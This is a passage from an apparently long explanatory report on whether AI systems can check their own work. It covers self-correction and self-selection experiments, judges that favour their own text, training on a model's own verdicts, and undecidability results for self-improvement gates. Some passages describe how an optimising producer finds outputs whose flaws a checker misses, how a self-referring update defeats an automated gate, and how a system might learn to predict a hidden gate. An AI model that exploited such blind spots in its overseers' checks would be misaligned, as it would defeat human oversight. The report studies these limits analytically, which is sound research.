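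- V is sound for every single output. Whatever the question, the wrong answer and the prover, V accepts with probability at most s.
- The model succeeds only on average. It is β-self-proving if V accepts its answers to randomly drawn questions with probability at least β.

It follows that the model answers correctly with probability at least β − s. Here s is the chance that a wrong answer is accepted, not the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. But when s is small, acceptance is strong evidence even if the model is poor. Suppose s is 0.001 and a model gets only 100 of 1,000 answers right, but proves all 100. On average, fewer than one of the 900 wrong answers will be accepted, so about 99% of the accepted answers are right. A rejection may be less informative, because a model can have the right answer and fail to prove it.

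To demonstrate the method, Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers correct. Such a proof can be short. For example, 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 because 6 divides both, and any number that divides both must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which equals 6.

Despite the title, the model depends on an external verifier to establish that its answers are correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that the method relies on hand-crafted verifiers. A person has to define the function that gives the right answers, write V to match it, and prove that V is sound. This is straightforward for greatest common divisors, but for the hospital's question, any mistake about what counts as a stay would carry over into V.

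### A task that is easier to do than to check

Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing's work showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the writer needs only one program and can choose a simple one, while the verifier must handle any program submitted. The verifier could reject every program it cannot analyze, which would make it sound but not complete. It could also require evidence. If the writer states that the program stops within 10,000 steps, the verifier can check this by running it for 10,000 steps.

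Checking never has to be harder than finding if we can choose what counts as evidence. If some method finds a proof whenever one exists, a verifier could ask for no evidence and run that method itself.

The example does identify a real danger, because whoever produces an output controls how hard it is to check. Programmers often find it easier to write their own code than to validate someone else's. A cooperative producer makes checking easier, but one that searches for outputs that pass will tend to find those whose flaws the checker overlooks, even without intending to deceive.

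### Does ordinary work resemble a Sudoku?

AI researchers disagree about whether the work people want to delegate to AI is easier to check than to do. Those who believe it is easier to check cite everyday experience. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and auditors often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. Customers can tell whether software is useful even if they could never write it. These checks are imperfect, but delegation only requires a reasonable chance of catching bad work, and reviewers can send back anything too obscure to judge.

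Sceptics reply that these examples are a biased sample, because people prefer to outsource work that they can check. They add that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every error. If reviewers faced a death sentence for missing a mistake, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The clearest example is security, where an attacker needs only one flaw, so a defender has to examine the whole program. This makes it easier to write secure software than to verify that someone else's software is secure.

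The optimists' best answer is that the checker can have help. Finding a flaw in a large program may take weeks, but once someone points it out, others can confirm it quickly, if necessary by carrying out the attack. In contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, even laypeople can usually recognise the trick when shown it. Other AI systems could therefore search for flaws, and people would only have to judge the flaws those systems report.

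Sceptics argue that if some flaws are hard to recognise even after someone has pointed them out, we would mostly miss them, so having seen few is weak evidence that they are rare. Juries hear each side's lawyers point out the holes in the other's case and still often get the verdict wrong. Optimists respond that in some fields the truth eventually comes out, so we can look there for flaws that took an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm.

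Both sides rely mostly on anecdotal evidence, but they also apply different standards. The sceptics are right about most complex work if a check has to catch every error, including deliberately hidden ones. But often a check only has to make bad work rare or not worth attempting, and by that standard the optimists have a good case, at least where a single missed error is not a disaster.

Complexity theory covers only part of the disagreement. In principle, one could count the solutions of an enormous Sudoku by trying every possible grid, though it would take far too long. But no procedure, however slow, can answer "Which school would suit my daughter best?" from the question alone, because the question does not specify what makes a school suitable for her.

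### Measuring the gap

How much a model gains by checking its own work can also be measured. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation–verification gap* for a model f that produces answers and a model g that scores them:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

J(f) is the average quality of f's answers, which for a maths test is the share that are right. û_g is the score g gives an answer, and w turns that score into a weight, for example 1 if the answer passes a threshold and 0 if it fails. f[w(û_g)] is the set of answers left after this filtering. When g and f are the same model, the gap is the gain from self-checking. The hypothetical self-check in the previous section raised the share of right answers from 70% to 73.5%, so its gap is 3.5 percentage points.

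A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the improvement on each question by the largest possible improvement and average the results. If all the questions were alike, the invented self-check would have a relative gap of about 12%.

The researchers tested base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model produced 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. The table gives results for the Qwen-2 models, with accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points in parentheses. On school maths and Sudoku, the models reasoned in writing before judging an answer. On trivia, the score was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct".

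| Model size (billions of parameters) | School maths | Trivia | 4 × 4 Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.2 (+0.2) | 6.5 (−0.1) | 0.7 (−0.1) |
| 1.5 | 48.8 (+1.3) | 13.9 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) |
| 7 | 76.4 (+2.4) | 29.1 (+0.8) | 2.1 (−0.1) |
| 72 | 81.7 (+2.5) | 41.5 (+0.3) | 8.8 (+17.0) |

In school maths the gap is small for every model size, but the relative gap rises from 0.4% for the smallest model to 20.2% for the largest. Song and colleagues conjecture that, with a suitable method of judging, the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. With less suitable methods, self-checking can make results worse. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model scored maths answers by the probability of the word "Correct" and kept the highest-scoring ones, its accuracy fell by up to 5.6 points.

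Song and colleagues also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves in this way. Their full results are less clear, because two of the three small models they name have mostly positive gaps, though some are tiny.

Checking a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid means looking at four rows, four columns and four boxes, which a very short program can do perfectly. Yet most of the models gained nothing from checking their solutions, while the largest Qwen-2 model tripled its accuracy. A check that is easy in the sense of complexity theory helps a model only if the model can carry it out. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen plenty of maths checking in their training text but little Sudoku checking.

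The researchers also trained models on the answers the models themselves had approved, then repeated the process. On school maths, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The models' answers also became less varied, partly because the models kept approving the same wrong answers. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, variety held up when the researchers filtered its answers against the correct ones, but declined when a much larger but fallible model did the filtering.

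### Facts: recall and recognition

The gap for trivia is close to zero at every model size. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model can name the author of a book only if it learned the fact in training, and it has nothing else to consult when it checks the name. A Sudoku solution, by contrast, can be checked against the rules of the puzzle. However, they tested only one method of judging trivia answers, which did not include written reasoning.

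A model can sometimes recognize a correct answer that it can't recall, just as people who can't think of a name can pick it out of a list. To answer an open question, the model has to produce the right answer out of everything it could write, while checking a proposed answer only requires a yes or a no. If the model has learned a fact only weakly, it may be able to check the answer without being able to produce it.

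Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this under controlled conditions in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They trained eight open models on these sentences, two from each of four families. At each stage, they asked the models to state each fact, confirm a correct version and reject a false one.

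The models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For a while, verification was well above chance when recall was near zero, but with enough training the gap usually disappeared. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

After training on sentences that changed a fact, the models stated the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they still confirmed the old one as well as the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a *multi-verse* state. The training sentences never said that the old answer was wrong, and in practice the updates a model receives usually don't either.

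Commercial models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families showed similar patterns. For example, GPT 5.4 gave the right score for about 50% of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games and Alice is right. If the model judges each score separately, it will accept only Alice's in 70% of cases, only Bob's in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%.

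Random guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions and almost nothing on naming a score, which helps make the advantage for checking look large. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract what always giving the best single answer would achieve. GPT 5.4 then has 34 out of a possible 50 points for verification and 50 out of 100 for recall, which are hard to compare because the maximums differ.

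Alice's score also comes from outside the model. By proposing it, she supplies information that the model could not reliably recall and now only has to recognise. A model that checks its own answers gets no such help. The study defines a measure for self-checking but does not test whether models improve by choosing among their own answers, so its results do not contradict the near-zero gaps that Song and colleagues found for trivia.

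Recognition also depends on the same training text as recall, so if the text is wrong, both are likely to be wrong. In the experiment with invented facts, the models confirmed after training that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari, and the researchers counted this as correct verification, although neither the cure nor the disease exists.

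## How well models judge their own work

A model can use its judgement to revise an answer or to choose the best of several it has produced. The experiments on the generation–verification gap tested the second approach. Revision is riskier because the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Experiments from 2023 and 2024

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds and without outside help. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, but the results exposed a flaw in how researchers had measured self-correction.

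Earlier studies reported large gains from this kind of review, but they stopped it as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%. The stopping rule protects right answers from revision and reveals which answers are wrong, which helps a lot when a question has only five options. A model that started with 75.8% right and guessed at random among the untried options whenever it was wrong would, on average, find half of the missing answers in two more guesses. That would raise its score to 87.9% without any self-criticism.

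Outside information can also enter through the prompt. In one writing task from an earlier study, the review prompt described the requirements more fully than the first prompt did, and revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Some of the damage in these experiments came from the wording of the review prompt. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that asking a model to "find problems" pushes it to change its answer. They used neutral wording and turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.92% to 76.49% with one prompt design, but fell from 75.35% to 74.77% with another. These changes are too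 small to show that the model can usefully correct itself, but they suggest that the prompt caused most of the drop to 41.8%. Huang and colleagues had also tried more neutral wording with GPT-4-Turbo, which ended within a point of its original score on these questions.

Voting worked much better than reviewing. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 nine attempts at each maths problem and took the most common answer, a method called *self-consistency* or majority voting. Accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single attempt to 88.2%. When three copies of the model debated instead, with the same total of nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%. Voting is an internal check, so internal checks can help when a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next.

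Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's judgement with that of a sound verifier, a program that always knew whether a solution was right. They used four kinds of problem:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a graph so that no two joined points have the same colour.
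- In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with its terms disguised.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again if it rejected the solution. In the simplest condition with an outside checker, GPT-4 received the same question up to 15 times, with no feedback, until the checking program accepted a solution. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each condition. The last two columns come from a separate test of GPT-4 as a verifier.

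| Problem | First attempt | Self-critique | Up to 15 attempts with sound verifier | Right solutions GPT-4 accepted | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

Checking a graph colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. GPT-4's main fault was rejecting 113 of 118 correct colourings, many of which it then replaced with worse ones. It was also slightly more likely to accept a wrong colouring than a correct one, so its approval was weak evidence that a colouring was wrong.

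Blocksworld is an exception to the general failure of self-critique. GPT-4's approval multiplied the odds that a plan was right by about 4.6, and self-critique raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. In the Game of 24, the factor was higher, about 7.6, but only 5% of first attempts were right. If GPT-4's measured approval rates for right and wrong answers also held for those attempts, only about 29% of the ones it approved would be right. Self-critique reduced the number of solved problems from five to three, but that drop is too small to conclude much from.

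Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little as long as the verifier is sound. Their results support this in three of the four tasks. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also identified the first error.

### Missing an error because of whose it is

When a model leaves an error in place, it may lack the knowledge to recognise the error, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these cases by planting the same error either in the user's message or in text presented as the model's own unfinished answer. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to faulty steps in maths solutions.

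Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model's accuracy is 80% when the error is the user's but only 20% when the same error is in its own text, its blind spot is 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

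The blind spot seems to come largely from training. People who write example answers for a language model to imitate rarely include a mistake and its correction. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often mark a change of mind. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. Training one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

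*Reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small or even negative blind spot. Developers typically train these models by rewarding answers that match known correct ones. The models therefore learned to correct themselves partly through an outside reference, though they don't need one when they later do so.

The 64.5% figure comes from errors planted in the models' text. Models may not miss the same share of fixable errors in everyday use, because a model might carry on from a planted mistake that it would never make itself. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from the user, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models knew enough to catch at least that share, but may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. This blind spot is a failure to use information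 the system already has, so better training can remove it, whereas the report's central argument concerns information the system lacks.

Recognising that an answer is wrong is different from finding the mistake. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models write their reasoning as separate steps. When an oracle identified a final answer as wrong, the model looked for its first faulty step, went back to the step before it, and continued from there. This method improved results by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

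In that experiment the model located the mistake by itself, but the oracle's verdict determined whether it should look for one. Some of the questions were multiple-choice, so a model that keeps trying under an oracle can succeed by eliminating wrong options, as in the earlier calculation. When the model also had to decide which answers were wrong, the method still gave a net gain, while other self-correction methods sometimes spoiled more answers than they fixed.

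### Choosing among several answers

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested how well models pick out their own right answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a maths competition. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program can grade them exactly. For each of 86 problems, each model produced eight solutions and then selected one using its own judgement.

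GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right solution for 47 problems (54.7%) but selected a right one for only 36 (41.9%). Jain calculates that the model's selection achieved 36% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice. This implies that a single solution was right about 35% of the time, so the model's judgement gained about seven percentage points over a random choice and fell about thirteen short of perfect selection. A second model, Gemini-3.5-flash, achieved 43% of the possible improvement. Majority voting did not solve the problem, because the answers were too diverse.

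An outside model helped only if it was capable enough. Compared with self-selection, using a stronger model from a different family to select answers raised the result by 3.5 points, while using a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. These differences amount to only three and two of the 86 problems, so another set of problems might give a different result.

Jain also claims that the shortfall widens as models become better at producing answers. The stronger of the two models had the larger shortfall, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and a model that produces more correct solutions also has more of them to miss. The study is a single-author conference contribution covering mid-tier models and one type of task.

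*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen model answered each trivia question 32 times. At least one answer was right for 87.9% of the questions. Majority voting selected a right answer for 77.1%, and a probe that read the model's internal activations did so for 77.8%. The gap between the probe's score and the share of questions with at least one right answer grew from 2.4 percentage points with two attempts to 10.1 with 32. Part of that growth probably comes from lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts and which no internal check could be expected to recognise as right.

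In another comparison, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a much larger Qwen model scored 12 of its own solutions per problem. Selecting solutions by these scores worked no better than majority voting, and it did worse on one set of olympiad problems. The paper takes this as direct evidence that a model can't judge its own outputs, but it only tested asking the model for scores. According to *V1*, models are substantially better at comparing two solutions than at scoring each one separately. Such comparisons need no outside information, so some of the shortfall comes from using the model's abilities poorly.

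None of these selection experiments tested the flagship models of autumn 2026, which may do better, so the results are best read as measurements of particular models and methods.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Majority voting compares answers as they stand, which works well for numbers but less well for sentences. *Semantic entropy* extends the idea to free text. The system answers the same question several times, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, and calculates

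H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is zero. The more evenly the answers spread over different meanings, the higher it is.

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of Australia. If it answers Canberra every time, in ten different wordings, the answers share one meaning and form a single group, so the semantic entropy is zero. If five answers are Canberra and five are Sydney, the entropy is one bit, which is a useful warning that at least half of the answers may be wrong. But if all ten are Sydney, the entropy is zero again. Semantic entropy detects inconsistency, so it cannot distinguish an error the model repeats every time from a correct answer it repeats every time.

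Majority voting has the same weakness. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, it works better on arithmetic, where several routes can lead to the right answer, than on questions where a model has a systematic bias.

### Judges that prefer their own text

Developers often use one model to grade the output of several others. A judge with a *self-preference* rates its own text more highly than equally good text from another source. A blog post, *Why AI Systems Can't Catch Their Own Mistakes*, summarises research from 2024 in which GPT-4 distinguished its own text from that of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. After training on only 500 examples, two weaker models did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more favourably it rated that text.

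The post attributes this to *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own text has low perplexity for it, and judges tend to favour text they find predictable. If this explanation is right, hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, because the wording will still be familiar. In Tsui's experiment, by contrast, the wording was identical and only the apparent author changed. Presenting a model's answer as somebody else's may make the model more willing to correct it, but won't make the answer seem less familiar.

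When a model rates its own work above others', its work may be better. To measure a model's bias toward its own work, researchers have to separate that bias from differences in quality, which requires a standard other than the model's own ratings.

A model could compensate for its biases if it knew what they were. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares six small and medium-sized models with three frontier models on how well they describe their own behaviour, such as their tendency to flatter users. The frontier models' descriptions were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models'. Their predictions about themselves also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, which suggests that they were predicting how AI assistants behave in general. The tests did not cover whether answers were right, so a model could fail them and still be good at spotting errors in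 a proof.

### Training models to check themselves

The most direct way to improve self-checking is to train for it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of three Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model to solve maths problems, rewarding each right answer, and another only to judge its own solutions, rewarding each right verdict.

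The researchers then tested the models on solutions written by a different model. The smallest model judged 45.6% of them correctly before training, 46.0% after training to solve problems, and 62.3% after training to judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve self-checking to match. The results for the largest model are less clear, because its judging accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8% after training to solve problems and to 69.5% after training to judge.

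Training to judge also made the models better at solving problems. Across six maths tests, the largest model solved an average of 38.4% of the problems after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve. The version trained to judge used about a quarter as much text to reach its answers.

The outside reference in this experiment was a set of known answers. A program compared every solution with the known answer, and the result determined whether the model earned its reward. After training, the model can check new solutions without the known answers, but its standard for checking came from them. The researchers also left out problems that the model got wrong on every attempt. This made training more efficient, but the model got no practice at rejecting its answers to the problems that were hardest for it.

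A separate verifier trained from known answers can do even better on a suitable task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model made 32 attempts at each puzzle, and the comparison covered puzzles with both right and wrong attempts. Majority voting selected a wrong attempt 24.7% of the time, and selecting by the model's own confidence did about as badly. The trained verifier selected a wrong attempt only 3.1% of the time. Countdown suits this approach because the puzzle states everything needed to check a solution.

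### Training on the model's own verdicts

Developers can also train a model without known answers by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. One method treats the model's most common answer to each question as correct and rewards the model for giving it. This can work surprisingly well. Suppose a model attempts 100 questions. On 70 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. A single attempt at each question will get 51 right on average. If training makes the model always give its most common answer, it will get 70 right.

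The same training lowers accuracy on the other 30 questions, because the model now always gives the wrong answer where it was sometimes right before. Because the reward measures agreement, a model could also earn a perfect reward by giving one fixed answer to every question. Its accuracy would collapse, and only a comparison with known answers would reveal this.

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how far training on a model's own verdicts can go. They used logic puzzles about groups of people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the task is to work out who is who. Training used no correct solutions:

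1. The model produced eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. It judged each solution 16 times.
3. A solution counted as right if a large enough share of the verdicts approved it, and as wrong if the same share rejected it. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. They trained the model to prefer the solutions it had approved to those it had rejected.

In a second version, the model criticised and rewrote its solutions, and learned from cases where it rejected one attempt and approved the next. For comparison, the researchers trained models with labels from the correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved.

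| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

Training on its own verdicts gave the largest Gemma model 87% of the improvement that correct labels gave, which is strong evidence that a capable model can learn a good deal from its own judgement. The other models did less well, and the comparison is with only one round of training on correct labels. A second round with correct labels, on harder puzzles, raised the 4B model from 46.6% to 53.3%, while its best result from several rounds of training on its own verdicts was 44.8%.

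Self-training also improved the models' checking. In a test with 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to training puzzles, the 4B model at first accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that a solution was right by only 1.2. After one round of training on its own verdicts, it accepted 31 right solutions and 9 wrong ones, which raised that factor to 3.4. This is possible because the combined result of 16 verdicts is more reliable than a single verdict, and training teaches the model to match the combined result.

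However, training mostly made the model more consistent at solving puzzles it could already solve. After three rounds, the success rate of a single attempt had risen from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 32 attempts had risen only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

The experiment still used correct answers to choose its settings. The "own verdicts" column for the Gemma models gives the result for the best of four thresholds for accepting a solution. At the worst threshold, the 12B model did not improve and the 1B model fell to 5.6%. Someone without the correct solutions would not know which threshold to choose. The researchers also compared wordings of the request to check a solution, using verdicts from a stronger model that could see the correct answers. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy at judging the puzzles ranged from 68.3% to 90.0% depending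 on the wording.

The gains were smaller on ordinary maths. After the 4B model trained on its own verdicts about a broad set of reasoning questions, its score rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on one standard maths test and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables. On school maths it stayed at about 89%. Qi and colleagues suspect the gains were smaller because the model could not reliably tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones on open-ended questions, although they could not rule out other causes.

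Some methods that need no human-written answers still use an outside reference. In Absolute Zero, which Qi and colleagues discuss, a model invents programming problems and solves them, and a code interpreter runs the programs to check the solutions. Another method, INTUITOR, rewards the model for its own confidence, so the reward needs no outside reference. Researchers still use questions with known answers to test whether the model has improved.

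## What the undecidability theorems prove, and what they do not

The experiments described so far measured particular models, and later models may judge their own work better. Some authors argue for a limit that no model could overcome, based on theorems that logicians proved between 1931 and 1955. These theorems apply to every computer program or formal theory that meets their conditions, however capable it is. They also limit outside checkers, so they do not by themselves show that AI systems need one.

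### Four theorems

*Rice's theorem* (1953) concerns what programs do, such as whether they answer every input correctly, rather than features of their text, such as length. No method can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) states the theorem formally. Let φₓ be the function that program number x computes, which is undefined on inputs where the program runs for ever, and let P be a set containing some but not all computable functions of this kind. Then no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether φₓ belongs to P.

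For example, suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether that program outputs 1 when given 0. To find out whether some program M ever halts, we could write a new program that runs M and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 exactly when M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

The undecidability theorems imply that an AI system that writes code has no method that correctly decides, for every program it could write, whether the program works. They don't prove that the question is undecidable for any single program, because either "yes" or "no" is the right answer for that program, and a checker that always prints that answer will be right about it.

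The theorems of Kurt Gödel, Martin Löb and Alfred Tarski concern formal theories instead. A theory T consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences. Here T must include basic arithmetic, and a program must be able to list its axioms. Logicians assign each sentence φ a code number, ⌜φ⌝, which allows sentences about numbers to express facts about other sentences. Let Prov(⌜φ⌝) be the sentence that expresses "T proves φ", and Con(T) the sentence that expresses "T proves no contradiction". The theorems are as follows:

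- Gödel's second theorem (1931): if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).
- Löb's theorem (1955): if T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T proves φ.
- Tarski's theorem (1936): the language of arithmetic has no formula True(x) such that, for every sentence φ of that language, True(⌜φ⌝) holds exactly when φ does.

None of these theorems applies directly to a language model, which may contradict itself and doesn't derive its answers from axioms. In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) applies them by assuming that an AI system's reasoning component is a consistent formal theory.

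On that assumption, Gödel's second theorem means that the system can't prove that its own theory is free of contradictions. Such a proof would give little assurance anyway, because a contradictory theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency. It would be like Reid's example of asking a man who may be dishonest whether he is honest.

A stronger theory can prove Con(T), for instance by taking it as an axiom, but that theory cannot prove its own consistency. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how Turing studied the effect of repeating this step, even infinitely many times. With the right choices along the way, every true sentence stating that all whole numbers pass a particular mechanical test becomes provable at some stage. But no mechanical method can always make the right choices.

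Löb's theorem limits T's ability to prove that its own theorems are true. T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it already proves φ. An AI system deciding whether to hand over to a successor that reasons in the same theory therefore cannot prove in advance that the successor's conclusions will be true. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". The sentence "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to Con(T), so a theory that proved Con(T) would also prove 0 = 1.

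The proof of Tarski's theorem resembles the liar paradox. If True(x) existed, one could construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not. A system limited to the language of arithmetic therefore can't define truth for all of its own sentences, though it can still prove that 17 times 23 is 391. A richer language can define truth for arithmetic, but not for itself. Majumdar mistakenly writes "whatever T proves is true" as one formula about all sentences. Without a definition of truth, T can express this principle only one sentence at a time.

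### A gate that is wrong whatever it decides

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that propose changes to their own code. An automated gate V examines the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and must accept or reject q in finite time. Every program has a true score J, and q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). To keep the proof simple, they set a program's score to 1 if it outputs 1 when given 0, and to 0 otherwise. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

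No gate can be both. Let p be a program that scores 0, and let q be a program that does the following when given 0:

1. It runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has approved a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has blocked an improvement. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs like q, which refer to their own text, exist.

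The gate has the full text of both programs, so it lacks no information. If it ran q to find out what q does, q would run the gate, which would run q again, and the gate would never reach a decision.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit update that defeats the gate, and a second theorem about a task that looks easier. In this task, a search procedure only has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any, and it may read the code that generates the list. This is also impossible, because the generator can propose a program that runs the search procedure and is an improvement only if the procedure does not choose it.

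Several changes to the gate seem to offer a way out:

- The gate could toss coins and err with probability at most 1/3. But an ordinary program could then work through every possible sequence of tosses and give the more probable verdict, which would always be right. The first theorem rules out such a program.
- The developers could hide the gate's code. This makes it harder for anyone to construct the update that defeats the gate, but the update still exists. A system that sees which of its proposals pass may also learn to predict the gate.
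- The gate could keep a memory of earlier decisions. For every state of that memory, there is still an update on which the gate fails.

A time limit restores both guarantees. Let the bounded score be 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A search procedure can then run the current program and a fixed number of proposals for T steps each, and choose a proposal with a higher bounded score if there is one. The self-referring program can no longer defeat this procedure, because it would have to run the whole search, which takes more than T steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

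These guarantees cover only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues prove that every update in a series can raise the bounded score while lowering the true score. Suppose there are ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly to finish any within the time limit. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
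|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate's verdict on the bounded score is correct at every step, and the example involves no deception. But the gate can't detect the loss of correct answers that arrive after the time limit. The remedy is to test the program occasionally with a much longer limit. The example shows that such a decline is possible, but not how often it happens in real development.

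### A program that a trusted system cannot judge

A system that can answer "don't know" avoids the dilemma of the gate but still faces a limit. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, be trusted and have human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it is right whenever it does not abstain. It is *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

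The proof uses a system A that judges whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they halt on every input. Its possible answers are "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" and "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes as input another program P together with a trace, which is a step-by-step record of A's work on P:

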